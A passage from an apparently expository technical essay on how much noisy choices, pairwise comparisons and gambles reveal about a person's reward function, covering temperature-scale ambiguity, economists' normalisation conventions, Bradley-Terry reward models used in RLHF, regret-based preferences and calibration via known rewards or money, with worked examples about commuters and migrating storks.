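Q(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + γ λ log Σ exp(Q(s′, a′) / λ) ]

and multiply both sides by c. Inside the exponential, Q / λ equals cQ / cλ, so

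cQ(s, a) = E[ cR(s, a, s′) + γ cλ log Σ exp(cQ(s′, a′) / cλ) ]

This is the same equation with cR, cλ and cQ in place of R, λ and Q. The equation has only one solution, so cQ gives the action values of a person with reward cR and temperature cλ. That person chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(cQ / cλ) = exp(Q / λ), so the two people have the same policy.

The proof doesn't depend on the value of γ or the transition probabilities, so a person with reward R and temperature λ behaves exactly like one with reward cR and temperature cλ in every environment and at every discount rate. Theorem 2 doesn't remove this ambiguity, because doubling λ in its equations doubles the reward that solves them. Ben's 86% and 73% fit a reward of 20 an hour with λ = 10 just as well as a reward of 2 an hour with λ = 1.

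The argument for Boltzmann-rational policies is shorter because their action values don't depend on λ. Multiplying every reward by c multiplies these values by c, so dividing them by cλ instead of λ gives the same policy.

For Ana, 88% means a gap of about 2 if λ is 1 and about 20 if λ is 10. If the 88% came from 100 mornings, a 95% confidence interval for gap / λ would run from about 1.4 to 2.6. With 10,000 mornings, the interval would narrow to between 1.93 and 2.05, but the gap could still be 2, 20 or 0.002, depending on λ.

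Because of the same symmetry, we can predict Ana's behaviour without knowing the unit of reward. A reward of −10 a block with λ at 7.7 gives the same 97% after the roadworks as −1 a block with λ at 0.77. But an inferred reward has to be used with the λ that was assumed when inferring it. If an analyst infers a gap of 20 by assuming λ = 10, and a colleague then uses that reward with λ = 1, the colleague will predict that Ana takes the long route about twice in a billion mornings.

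A different model of noise does not by itself reveal the unit of reward. Skalse and Abate prove that if a person's policy changes continuously with their reward, and multiplying the reward by a positive number never changes the policy, then the person behaves the same way under every reward. This is because the policy stays the same as any reward is scaled down towards zero, so by continuity it must be the policy for the all-zero reward. In any continuous model where rewards affect behaviour, then, behaviour must sometimes depend on the size of the reward. But the model has to specify how much noise goes with a reward of a given size, and if that amount is free to vary, so is the unit.

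At a fixed temperature, Skalse and Abate find that either kind of noisy policy identifies the reward up to shaping and S′-redistribution, which changes the rewards for different next states without changing their average. The second ambiguity is the one that left Ana's feelings about the drawbridge unclear, and Cao and colleagues avoid it by not letting the reward depend on the next state. If the temperature is unknown, the reward can also be multiplied by any positive constant. Another of Skalse and Abate's theorems shows that these three changes are exactly the ones that preserve the ranking of all policies by expected return. Noisy choices at an unknown temperature therefore reveal as much about Ana's reward as a complete ranking of all her possible policies in that environment.

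### How economists set the unit

Economists who study dynamic discrete choice have long dealt with this problem by convention. In the model that Rawat and Rust describe, a random shock added to each action's value Q(s, a) represents the influences the observer can't see, and the person picks the action with the highest total. The shocks are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer right tail, whose spread depends on a scale parameter σ. Averaging over the shocks gives choice probabilities proportional to exp(Q(s, a) / σ), so σ plays the same role as λ.

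Kang proves that the economists' model and the entropy-regularised one have the same action values and policy when σ and λ are both 1 and the shocks average zero. No record of states and actions can then distinguish them. The models differ only in their explanation for Ana's long walks, which is a taste for randomness in the entropy-regularised model and errands in the economists' model.

Doubling every value and every shock changes none of the choices. Economists therefore fix the variance of the shocks, usually by setting σ = 1, which gives the shocks a standard deviation of about 1.28. Van der Laan and colleagues explain that the data don't separately identify the temperature and the scale of the reward, so they set the temperature to 1 and report rewards "in these normalized units". Rawat and Rust include σ in their formula for choice probabilities but drop it without comment when they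 recover value differences from the logs of those probabilities, which amounts to setting it to 1. Cao and colleagues point out that a popular family of maximum-entropy methods in machine learning also implicitly sets λ = 1. An analyst who uses one of these methods may not realize that the rewards are measured in units of the temperature.

A second convention deals with the unknown function v. The economist assumes that in every state the reward for one action, the anchor, is known, and usually sets it to zero. In the work on bus-engine replacement that Kang uses as an example, the anchor is replacing the engine. Putting a zero reward into Theorem 1's formula gives

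V(s) = γ E[V(next state) after the anchor] − λ log π(anchor|s)

There is one such equation for each state, and together they have a single solution. Once the economist has V, the formula gives every other reward. Kang credits this result to the economists Magnac and Thesmar. This result doesn't fix the unit, because multiplying λ by ten multiplies V and every other reward by ten and leaves the anchor at zero.

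Kang calls the anchor a normalisation, not a restriction, because the model can still fit any noisy policy. Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous", and they are right to worry when the environment may change. Suppose Ben gets 2 for each hour he spends in the library, and an economist anchors the park by assuming that choosing it always pays zero. This is false when Ben is already in the library, since he gets 2 for that hour whatever he chooses next. The economist will infer a reward of 1.8 for choosing the library, which fits the 86% of the time Ben chooses it. But if his discount rate falls to 0.5, the economist will still predict 86%, when the correct figure is 73%.

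Setting the temperature to 1 can't cause this kind of error. As long as Ana's true temperature is constant, some reward at λ = 1 reproduces her behaviour in every environment. Fixing the temperature is therefore safer than fixing the anchor when predicting one person. This may be why economists seldom argue about the temperature convention.

### What a wrong temperature leaves intact

Skalse and Abate study which mistakes a learner can make about the model of behaviour and still infer an adequate reward. When the data come from a different model than the one the learner assumes, the assumed model passes their test if every reward the learner could infer ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward.

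By this standard, both the Boltzmann-rational and the entropy-regularised models are robust to a wrong temperature but to no other misspecification. This holds even if the true temperature depends on the person's reward, as it would if people with more at stake concentrated harder. A wrong temperature rescales the inferred reward, which leaves the ranking unchanged. For example, a learner who assumes λ = 1 when Ana's temperature is 10 infers a tenth of her true reward, up to the usual shaping and redistribution.

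A robot that serves only Ana can therefore use the wrong temperature and still find her best plan, or choose correctly between any two plans for her in the environment where it learned her reward. It can also tell whether one plan falls short of her best by twice as much as another, because the error multiplies both shortfalls by the same number. If the robot needs only her best plan, the Boltzmann-rational model still works for almost any form of noise, as long as Ana takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often.

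Wrong assumptions about other parts of the model are more harmful. Neither model is robust to a wrong discount rate or wrong transition probabilities, even if the learner needs only the optimal policy. Skalse and Abate warn that mild errors in either can make the inferred reward very inaccurate.

The theorem covers one reward at a time, so a wrong temperature can still distort comparisons between people. A robot that assumes λ = 1 for both Ana and Ben infers Ana's reward divided by her true temperature and Ben's divided by his. Each inferred reward ranks that person's own plans correctly, but adding the two rewards mixes different units unless Ana and Ben have the same temperature.

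Take the robot that must block one of two streets. Ana's 88% gives a gap of 2 temperatures between her short route and her long one, and Ben's 73% gives a gap of 1. If the robot treats each gap as the loss from a blocked street and wants the smaller loss, its choice depends on temperatures it hasn't observed:

| Ana's temperature | Ben's temperature | Ana's loss | Ben's loss | Street to block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
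| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | Ben's |
| 10 | 10 | 20 | 10 | Ben's |
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 10 | Ana's |
| 10 | 1 | 20 | 1 | Ben's |

All four rows predict the same behaviour from both people, on these streets and on any others. The first two rows show that an error is harmless if it multiplies both temperatures by the same number, so knowing the ratio of the temperatures would be enough for the robot. Assuming that everyone has the same temperature sets that ratio to 1. With these percentages, the robot should block Ana's street instead of Ben's once Ben's temperature is more than about twice hers.

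## What comparisons and gambles reveal about reward differences

An observer can also ask people which of two things they prefer. Chatbot developers do this on a large scale in a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback. They show people two responses to the same prompt, ask which is better, and train a reward model, a program that scores responses, to predict the answers. Then they train the chatbot to produce responses with high scores.

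Most reward models rely on the Bradley-Terry model of how people answer, which has the same form as the models of noisy choice. If G(A) and G(B) are the returns of two courses of events and β is the inverse temperature, 1/λ, then

probability of preferring A to B = exp(βG(A)) / [exp(βG(A)) + exp(βG(B))]

Dividing this by the probability of preferring B and taking the natural logarithm gives the log-odds:

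log-odds of A over B = β × [G(A) − G(B)]

The log-odds are 0 when the answers split evenly, about 1 when A wins 73% of the time, 2 at 88% and 3 at 95%. Doubling the temperature has the same effect as halving the difference in return. In an example from *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), a person's accuracy on a pair drops from 90% to 75% when their temperature doubles.

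This model depends only on differences between returns, so adding a constant to every return doesn't change its predictions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that a reward model can also add a different constant for each prompt, because people only compare responses to the same prompt. A poem that scores 5 therefore isn't necessarily better than a recipe that scores 3. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), scores are comparable only between items connected by similar comparisons.

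### A prediction about three outings

Suppose Ana has a day off and can go to the coast (A), visit a museum (B) or stay at home (C). Over many repetitions of the question, she prefers the coast to the museum 88% of the time and the museum to home 73% of the time. So

β × [G(A) − G(B)] ≈ 2

β × [G(B) − G(C)] ≈ 1

Adding the two lines gives β × [G(A) − G(C)] ≈ 3, so Ana should prefer the coast to home about 95% of the time. The observer can test this by asking her. If the true figure is 60%, no set of returns fits her answers at any single temperature.

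Dividing one line by the other removes β. The reward gap between the coast and the museum is twice the gap between the museum and home, so the museum's reward is a third of the way from home's to the coast's. A ranking alone would allow any value between those two.

The unit of reward is still undetermined, because multiplying the returns and the temperature by the same number changes none of the answers. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, mostly leave the temperature out for this reason. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) keeps the temperature and requires the reward weights to add up to 1. Both conventions set a scale for the reward, but we still can't use the resulting numbers to measure how much Ana cares about her day off.

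### What each kind of question leaves open

Skalse and colleagues worked out what unlimited answers to several kinds of question reveal about the reward. Some questions are about whole trajectories, which begin in a starting state and go on forever. Others are about fragments, which are finite stretches of a trajectory with any number of steps, including zero. A lottery is a gamble that gives each of several trajectories a stated probability.

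Their theorems about noisy answers assume that the observer knows β. The last column of the table adds what remains open otherwise.

| Data | Open if β is known | Open if β is unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Noiseless ranking of whole trajectories | Shaping, positive scaling and, in some environments, more | The same |
| Noiseless ranking of fragments | At least positive scaling; at most any change that preserves the order of the rewards and keeps zero at zero | The same |
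| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Shaping | Shaping and positive scaling |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments | Nothing | Positive scaling |
| Choices between lotteries | Shaping and positive scaling | The same |

"Shaping" here means potential-based shaping with the same potential in every starting state. If the potentials differed, comparing trajectories from different starting states would reveal the difference. None of the five kinds of data determines the reward for steps that can never happen, either.

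If a person always picks the option with the higher return, their choices may reveal little more than the order of the returns, which isn't enough to choose between actions with uncertain outcomes. In an example from Knox and colleagues, a safe action gives a return of 0, and a risky one gives either a prize or −10 with equal probability. The risky action is better on average if the prize is 11, and the safe one is better if it is 9. Someone who ranks the three outcomes without error puts the prize first, the safe outcome second and the loss last in both cases, so we can't tell from their ranking which action to take.

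The resulting mistakes can be large. In *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) model a chatbot as choosing among strategies it has already learned, without always being able to tell which suits the query. They prove that for any way of training it on noiseless preferences, there is some objective for which the result falls short of the best achievable by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies. This is a worst-case result and is little guide to how a typical chatbot performs.

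Noiseless rankings of fragments sometimes also reveal ratios, because rewards add up over time. Suppose Ana ranks one hour of gardening equal to two hours of reading. If γ is 0.9, two hours of reading are worth 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 times as much as one hour, so an hour of gardening has 1.9 times the reward of an hour of reading. Skalse and colleagues use a tie like this to show that in some environments only the scale remains undetermined.

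Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories reveal every return up to a constant, and also up to a scale if β is unknown. They can also reveal how Ana feels about the drawbridge on her way to work, which neither optimal nor noisy behaviour could, because an observer can describe one walk with the bridge up and one with it down and ask which she prefers.

Noisy comparisons of fragments reveal the most. A fragment with no steps has a return of zero, so comparing a single step with it gives the reward for that step directly:

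R(s, a, s′) = log-odds of the step over nothing / β

If β is unknown, the rewards form a ratio scale. However, it is strange to ask Ana, or anyone else, whether she prefers walking one block to not walking it, while ignoring where the block takes her.

### Why mistakes are informative

Noisy comparisons can reveal more than noiseless ones because, as with noisy behaviour, the rate of mistakes depends on the size of the difference in reward. Skalse and colleagues warn that this advantage relies heavily on the exact form of the noise and on unlimited data, with each pair compared many times.

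Whitfill and Slocum (2025) point out in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that real datasets usually contain only one comparison of any two responses. A reward model therefore has to estimate the rate of mistakes from other pairs it treats as similar.

Whitfill and Slocum also object that choice rates can't measure large differences. Nearly everyone prefers a response without a spelling mistake to the same response with one, and accurate health information to dangerous advice. If both rates are close to 100%, the Bradley-Terry model gives the two improvements about the same importance. In principle, the rates could still differ. A rate of 99.9% means log-odds of about 6.9, and 99.9999% means about 13.8, or twice the difference in return. But the second rate allows only one mistake in a million answers, so if people press the wrong button once in a thousand times, the two observed rates will be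 almost the same.

### Gambles

Gambles offer a way to measure differences without counting mistakes, as they did in Amin and Singh's experiments. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that a person's choices between gambles determine a numerical utility if they meet four conditions:

- The person can rank any two gambles.
- The rankings are transitive, so someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
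- If one outcome ranks between two others, some gamble on those two is exactly as good as it.
- Mixing two gambles with the same third one, in the same proportions, doesn't change which is better.

The person then always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility.

Suppose Ana is indifferent between the museum for certain and a ticket that gives her a 30% chance of the coast and otherwise leaves her at home. Writing u for her utility,

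u(B) = 0.3u(A) + 0.7u(C)

which rearranges to

[u(B) − u(C)] / [u(A) − u(C)] = 0.3

The museum's utility is therefore three tenths of the way from home's to the coast's. Utilities of 0, 0.3 and 1 for home, museum and coast satisfy the equation, and so do −50, −20 and 50. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that the choices determine utility up to a positive affine transformation.

This also lets us predict other choices. If Ana is also indifferent between a walk in the park and an even chance of the museum or home, the park must be at 0.15. She should then be indifferent between the park and a gamble with a 15% chance of the coast and home otherwise. If she isn't, her choices break one of the conditions.

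Skalse and colleagues apply the theorem by treating a trajectory's return as its utility. Adding a constant to every return corresponds to shaping the reward, and multiplying every return by a positive number corresponds to scaling it. Preferences between lotteries therefore determine the reward only up to shaping and positive scaling, exactly as noisy comparisons of whole trajectories do when the temperature is unknown.

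Gambles also make it possible to compare reward differences of very different sizes. If someone is indifferent between a response with a spelling mistake and an otherwise perfect response with a 1-in-100,000 chance of dangerous advice, then the dangerous advice is 100,000 times as bad for them as the spelling mistake. This takes one careful answer instead of millions, provided that the person can think sensibly about so small a chance. They must also judge gambles only by expected return. If Ana dislikes gambling itself, she will demand a better chance of the coast before giving up the museum, and the museum's reward will seem closer to the coast's than it is.

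### The assumed shape of the noise

The estimate from comparisons, which put the museum a third of the way up, depends on how Ana makes mistakes. The Bradley-Terry model is equivalent to the economists' model with Gumbel shocks, and the difference between two such shocks follows a bell-shaped curve called the logistic distribution. Other curves turn the same 88% and 73% into different returns:

| Assumed noise in the difference | Museum's position, with home at 0 and the coast at 1 | Predicted preference for the coast over home |
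|---|---|---|
| Uniform, with no tails | 0.38 | 100% |
| Normal | 0.34 | 96% |
| Logistic (Bradley-Terry) | 0.33 | 95% |
| Cauchy, with heavy tails | 0.26 | 91% |
| Normal, but three times as large for the coast as for the museum or home | 0.19 | 93% |

Comparing the coast with home can rule out some of these. A prediction of 91% is easy to tell from one of 100%, but telling the logistic prediction from the normal one would take well over a thousand answers. The gamble put the museum at 0.3. That figure doesn't depend on the shape of the noise as long as the noise is symmetric, because Ana then chooses each side half the time when she is indifferent. If both methods measure the same thing, her noise has slightly heavier tails than the Bradley-Terry model assumes.

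Kallus (2025) warns in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* that assuming the wrong relation between reward and choice probability can bias the inferred rewards and the policies trained on them. Kallus's method learns a policy without assuming any particular relation and leaves the reward implicit.

The last row of the table allows some options to be noisier than others. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, study models of this kind, in which each response has its own average reward and its own amount of normally distributed noise. They show that comparisons don't determine the absolute level of the rewards or the joint scale of rewards and noise. To determine both, they also ask whether each response clears a low and a high quality threshold. If a response clears the low threshold 84% of the time and the high one 50% of the time,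 its noise has a standard deviation equal to the gap between the thresholds. That gap sets the unit of reward, so doubling both thresholds would double every reward.

Whitfill and Slocum tested the Bradley-Terry model against people's stated willingness to pay for the better of two chatbot responses, using more than 25,000 judgements. The amounts had a sharper peak and thinner tails than a logistic distribution, which they take as evidence against the model. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the model's logistic distribution describes noise in repeated answers about one pair, whereas the amounts also vary with how much the responses in each pair differ.

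They also found that a reward trained on the payments predicted new payments with 56% less squared error than one trained on choices alone. Part of that improvement may come from the units, because a reward trained on choices alone is measured in units of noise and could get every ratio of reward differences right while still predicting the wrong payment amounts.

### When attention varies

So far β has been the same for every question. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, lets it vary with how much attention a person gives to the difference between two options. Xing also adds a default η, which pulls the person towards one answer for reasons such as the order of the options:

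log-odds of A over B = η + β × [G(A) − G(B)]

An even split in people's preferences between two responses can mean that the responses are about equally good, or that one contains a serious error that few people notice. The Bradley-Terry model treats both cases as a small difference in reward.

Xing's Proposition 3 shows that this model can explain any set of comparison probabilities with any reward. One can pick whatever returns and attention levels one likes and set each default to the remainder:

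η = observed log-odds − β × [G(A) − G(B)]

Ana's answers gave log-odds of 2 for the coast over the museum, 1 for the museum over home and 3 for the coast over home. These answers are compatible with her liking home best. If the returns are 0 for the coast, 1 for the museum and 2 for home, and β is 1 throughout, defaults of 3, 2 and 5 for the three comparisons reproduce her answers exactly.

If an observer rules out defaults, Ana's answers determine the order of the returns but not the sizes of the gaps between them. Returns of 0 for home, 100 for the museum and 101 for the coast fit her answers if β is 2 when she compares the coast with the museum, 0.01 for the museum and home, and about 0.03 for the coast and home. The museum's return is then 99% of the way from home's to the coast's, instead of a third.

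The proof is one line of algebra. A model with a free parameter for every observation can fit any data, so the proof doesn't show that people's attention really varies this much. But an observer who infers reward differences from choice rates has to assume that attention is about equal across questions, and the rates alone can't justify that assumption. Randomising the order of the options would deal with one source of defaults, and Xing suggests that response times may help with attention.

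The test on three outings can also fail to detect habits. Suppose Ana's attention is constant but she has a habitual pull towards each option, such as a liking for familiar places. If the default for each pair is the difference between the two pulls, the log-odds still add up. The Bradley-Terry model then fits every answer, but it recovers her reward plus her habitual pulls.

Analysts can still fit a Bradley-Terry model when the log-odds don't add up. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that the fit converges to the closest set of Bradley-Terry probabilities, giving more weight to pairs that appear more often. In an example from Xing, the true returns of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0, and attention varies so that A beats B 60% of the time, A beats C 60% and B beats C 88%. The option with the higher return wins most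 of the comparisons in every pair, but with equal numbers of each comparison, the fitted model ranks B above A because beating C 88% of the time raises B's score.

Xing looked for this kind of inconsistency in 15,001 votes between 32 language models on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. No set of scores could represent about 4.2% of the weighted variation in the log-odds, whereas chance alone would produce 2.5% on average. The excess is statistically significant but small, and Xing acknowledges that pooling votes across people and prompts can also produce it.

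### Judging by regret

Another assumption concerns what people compare. Reward models usually assume that someone judging two fragments adds up the rewards in each. Knox and colleagues propose that people judge by regret, which is how far a fragment falls short of the best possible behaviour. When actions have certain outcomes and there is no discounting, the regret of a fragment is

regret = V(first state) − [sum of rewards + V(last state)]

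where V is the value under an optimal policy. In their example, one car speeds towards a brick wall but hasn't hit it yet, and another escapes a crash with only a scrape. The first has the higher sum of rewards, since the scrape costs something. The second has less regret, and most people would probably prefer it.

Knox and colleagues call a reward identifiable if comparisons determine which policies are optimal, even if the reward's scale remains unknown. They prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret are enough to identify a reward in this way, with or without noise. They also give three cases in which comparisons based on summed reward fail to do so.

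One case is noiseless comparison when outcomes depend on luck, as with the prizes of 9 and 11. Someone who judges by regret prefers the risky action when the prize is 11, even if it loses, and the safe action when the prize is 9, even if the risky one wins. Their answers therefore show which action is better on average.

Summed reward can also fail when journeys vary in length. If both fragments in every comparison have the same number of steps, adding a constant to the reward for each step raises both sums equally. Ana's answers would be the same whether a block had a reward of −1 or +1, but her best route would change, so regret would change too. This is consistent with Skalse and colleagues' result that noisy comparisons of fragments determine the reward completely, because their comparisons include fragments of different lengths, which reveal the constant.

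The third failure occurs when each fragment is a single step and the observer doesn't know the discount rate γ. The sum is then one reward, so it contains no information about γ, and a different γ can change the best policy.

Skalse and colleagues prove that knowing every action's regret, or how far it falls short of the best action, reveals no more about the reward than noisy choices at a known temperature do. Comparisons based on regret therefore can't show how Ana feels about the drawbridge.

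Knox and colleagues studied how people judge by having 50 people compare short drives by a delivery van in a simple computer game. They first taught the players the rewards as amounts of money, such as gaining $50 for reaching the destination and losing $50 for hitting a sheep. Regret predicted the players' 1,812 preferences better than summed reward did.

The experimenters could make this test only because they knew the rewards. When answers are based on regret, a different reward, equal to minus the regret of each step, has sums that predict them equally well. If Ana judges the first blocks of her two routes to work by regret, the short route's block scores 0 and the long route's scores −1.54. An analyst who assumes that she adds up rewards will mistake these scores for the rewards, which are actually −1 for both blocks. The mistaken reward still gives the right route, but it implies that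 Ana doesn't mind walking.

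## Fixing one person's unit by convention or by measurement

Several recent methods estimate a person's reward and temperature together, even though multiplying both by the same number changes none of the person's choices. In these papers, "identification" covers two procedures. One is a convention, which picks one pair from each family of equivalent pairs, such as the pair whose reward has size 1. The other is a measurement, which adds a fact that the choices don't contain, such as the price of a ticket.

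An artist who uses each sitter's head as the unit of length is following a convention. It gives the right proportions within each portrait but can't show which of two sitters is taller, which the artist could find out with a tape measure.

### Rewards of standard size

Zhu, Fang and Zheng (2026), in *TRAIL-IRL*, sort unlabelled journeys into groups. In their model, each journey comes from one of K rewards and one of H temperatures, in any combination, so two travellers can share a goal and differ in how steadily they pursue it. Two conditions make the rewards unique:

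- Centring: in every state, the weighted average of the rewards for the available actions is 0.
- Unit norm: the weighted sum of the squares of all the rewards is 1.

Shaping leaves one number per state undetermined, and centring fixes these numbers by imposing one condition per state. The unit norm fixes the scale of each reward. Zhu and colleagues prove that, under these conditions and in a known environment where every state can be reached from every other, sufficiently long journeys determine the rewards, the temperatures and the size of each group.

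We can treat Ana's choice of route as a single decision between two equally weighted options. Centring makes the options' rewards equal and opposite, and the unit norm then makes them 1 and −1, so the gap between them is 2 for anyone, whatever they choose. Ana's 88% implies a gap of twice her temperature, and Ben's 73% implies a gap equal to his, so her temperature must be 1 and his must be 2. An analyst who instead sets both temperatures to 1 finds gaps of 2 for Ana and 1 for Ben. Both accounts fit the data perfectly, but Ana and Ben differ only in temperature under the unit norm and only in reward when both temperatures are set to 1.

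In the simulations in *TRAIL-IRL*, the method works well once the convention is in place. Simulated travellers crossed a grid of 80 squares, each pursuing one of two rewards at a temperature of 0.5 or 1.5. As the journeys grew from 10 steps to 2,000, the estimated temperatures approached their true values, and the method sorted the journeys more accurately. In another test on several mixtures, with 300 journeys of 1,000 steps each, it found the right numbers of rewards and temperatures in 90–100% of runs.

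However, all the simulated rewards had norm 1. If Zhu and colleagues had multiplied them by ten and used temperatures of 5 and 15, the travellers would have made the same journeys, and the method would still have returned 0.5 and 1.5.

### Storks with less at stake

Zhu and colleagues also applied the method to the autumn migrations of 79 white storks, using 140 "bird-years", each one bird's recorded path from August to October. They divided the migration corridor into 7,893 cells, each 20 km across. The best model had four rewards and three temperatures: 0.544, 0.801 and 1.048.

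Two of the rewards favour flying south-west, one with more stops than the other. A third favours staying in the north, and a fourth favours flying farther south. Birds in the more direct south-western group averaged 0.17 years old, and those that stayed north averaged 2.4. Within a reward group, birds at higher temperatures generally flew less directly and kept less consistently to one direction.

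The evidence for more than one temperature is strong. Zhu and colleagues compared models by the Bayesian information criterion, which balances fit against the number of parameters (lower is better), and the best single-temperature model scored 179 points worse than the best model overall. A model with three rewards and three temperatures scored only 1.75 points worse than the best, so the evidence for exactly four rewards is weak.

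But the groups could differ in the size of their rewards instead of their temperatures. A bird with a temperature of 1.048 behaves exactly like one with a temperature of 0.544 whose reward is 0.52 times as large. If every stork had the low temperature of 0.544, the three groups would have rewards of size 1, 0.68 and 0.52. This version has the same number of parameters and the same score. The "high-temperature" birds may be careless, or may have less to lose from a detour, perhaps because they have larger fat reserves.

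Zhu and colleagues prove that a model with one shared temperature can't reproduce theirs, even if it has a separate reward for each combination of reward and temperature. The theorem requires the rewards in both models to have norm 1. Without this requirement, the shared-temperature model can match theirs exactly if each reward is divided by its original temperature, so the theorem gives no reason to favour temperature over stakes.

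A third possibility is that the fitted temperature partly reflects a goal that the reward leaves out. Birds with higher temperatures tended to fly farther forward than others in the same reward group on the same day. The gap between the low and high temperatures corresponds to about a quarter of the distance from last place to first. Zhu and colleagues connect this with earlier research in which the storks in front searched for rising air and the others followed. Finding rising air would be a missing goal, because the model's reward covers only where the bird is and whether it stays put.

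The theorem's guarantee also doesn't extend to this dataset. For a model of this size, the guarantee requires journeys of 189,431 daily steps, whereas a bird-year has about 74. Shorter journeys may be enough, but the proof doesn't show that they are.

### Other conventions

Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025), in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, study two noisy players in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss. The payoffs depend on a list of unknown weights θ, and both players have temperature τ. The players' choices determine θ/τ, which Virk and colleagues estimate by least squares. They then assume that θ has a known length C, normally 1, and compute

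τ = C / length of (θ/τ)

They also work out what happens when C is wrong. If the true length is 5 and the true temperature is 2, an analyst who assumes a length of 1 gets a temperature of 0.4. In simulations, they varied the assumed length from a tenth to ten times the true length, and the error in the relative sizes of the weights stayed low throughout.

If C came from outside the game, say from the prize money, and the players cared only about money, C would be a measurement in pounds. Setting C to 1 because some number is needed is a convention.

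*The Missing Coefficients* infers how much a user cares about each of several scored qualities of a text, and requires the user's weights to add up to 1. This rule suits the method because it uses the weights to blend specialised language models, and a blend depends only on their proportions. The rule would be a poor way to compare users, because someone who hardly cares about any of the qualities still gets weights that add up to 1, along with a high temperature.

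*Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (Helzner, 2026) assigns the worst outcome a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1. This makes it possible to estimate α, an inverse temperature that measures how closely someone's choices follow expected utility. However, α depends on the set of outcomes. If someone has an α of 10 and a new outcome is added that is ten times as far above the worst as the old best one was, the old best outcome's utility falls to 0.1, and α has to rise to 100 to describe the same choices among the old options. Helzner therefore compares α only between decision-makers who face the same set of outcomes. Even then, a higher α could mean that a decision-maker cares more about the difference between the best outcome and the worst.

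The choice of convention can also affect who seems noisier. Suppose two people choose among three places, both with a temperature of 1. The places are worth 0, 1 and 2 to the first person and 0, 1.99 and 2 to the second. With Helzner's endpoints, both get a temperature of 0.5. With centring and a unit norm, they get 1.22 and 1.06, so the first seems 15% noisier than the second. Similarly, whether storks with different goals share a temperature depends partly on the norm. The norm doesn't affect comparisons between storks with the same goal, because changing it rescales all their temperatures by the same factor.

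### Calibrating on a known reward

A robot can try to measure a person's temperature by giving them a task whose reward it already knows. If Ana plays a game in which one path earns 2 points more than another, and she takes the better path 88% of the time, her temperature is 1 point. If her temperature is the same on her way to work, where she takes the shorter route 88% of the time, losing that route would be as bad for her as losing 2 points in the game.

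Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) tested this kind of calibration in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*. In their simulations, a robot estimated β, the inverse temperature, from 5 queries for each of 4 known rewards, then used it to infer an unknown reward from 5 more queries. When the simulated people were very noisy, the robot chose much better plans for them than one that assumed β = 1, and did about as well as one that knew the true β.

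They also ran a study with 7 people, who gave 5 demonstrations and 5 comparisons for each of 5 rewards in a grid game. For each reward, the robot estimated β from the other four. Slippery controls made the demonstrations difficult, and learning from them with the fitted β gave better results than with β = 1. Fitting β mattered less for comparisons, because people answered them almost perfectly.

Calibration depends on the temperature carrying over from one task to another. The study tested this only between rewards in the same game, with the same controls. The same people were much noisier at one of demonstrations and comparisons than at the other, which suggests that the temperature may not carry over more widely. In the simulations, the fitted β was fairly stable across rewards for short-sighted people, but less so for people who were too optimistic or pessimistic about their chances. Ghosal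 and colleagues acknowledge that it may be hard to "incept" a reward into someone's head outside an experiment.

Calibration also assumes that the points matter to the player as much as the analyst supposes. If the game bores Ana, she might take the better path only 73% of the time. The robot would then estimate her temperature at 2 points and the loss of her short route on the street at 4 points instead of 2, because she cared less about the game. Calibration therefore measures Ana's temperature relative to what a point is worth to her. It gives two people a common unit only if a point is worth the same to both.

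Ghosal and colleagues advise guessing low when β is uncertain, because overestimating it makes a robot treat mistakes as strong evidence about the reward. Suppose the true gap between Ana's routes is 2 and her true β is 1. She takes the long route on 12% of mornings, but a robot that assumes β = 5 gives this a probability of about 1 in 22,000 under her true reward, so a single such morning would lead it to nearly rule that reward out. The advice makes sense for a robot that serves one person. If the robot compares losses between people, though, setting one person's β to half its true value can double that person's estimated loss.

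### Money as the unit

If people choose between options with different prices, an analyst can express their rewards in money. Tran and colleagues describe the standard approach for routes, which models a route's value as a weighted sum of features such as travel time and cost. With only those two features,

log-odds of route A over route B = [a × (minutes saved) + c × (pounds saved)] / λ

where a is what a minute is worth to the traveller and c is what a pound is worth. The choices determine a/λ and c/λ. Dividing one by the other gives a/c, the value of a minute in pounds, and λ cancels.

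Suppose the estimates for Ana are 0.2 per minute and 0.5 per pound. A minute is then worth 40p to her, or £24 an hour. If her short route saves 10 minutes and costs nothing extra, the log-odds of her taking it are 2, which gives the usual 88%. Losing the route would be as bad for her as losing £4. Multiplying her rewards and temperature by ten doesn't change the £4.

This is a real measurement, since the pound exists independently of Ana's choices, but it still requires a good model. Tran and colleagues point out that the analyst must know which routes she considered and use the right functional form for a route's value. If her short route is also prettier and the model ignores this, her estimated value of time may be too high. The worth of a pound must also stay about the same over the amounts involved, a reasonable assumption for a bridge toll but not for the price of a house.

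Now let Ben's estimates be 0.1 per minute and 0.1 per pound, and let his short route also save 10 minutes. His log-odds of taking it are 1, which gives a probability of 73%. A minute is worth £1 to him, so his loss is £10. Ana's loss is twice Ben's in units of noise but 40% of his in pounds.

Ben responds only a fifth as strongly to prices as Ana does, and the data are compatible with at least two explanations. Ben may be richer, so that a pound matters a fifth as much to him. In that case, they have the same temperature and Ana's loss is twice his. Or a pound may matter equally to both, in which case Ben's temperature is five times Ana's and his loss is larger. The two losses are equal if a pound matters 2.5 times as much to Ana as to Ben. A robot that adds up pounds treats a pound as mattering equally to everyone, which gives less weight to the losses of people with less money.

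### What response times add

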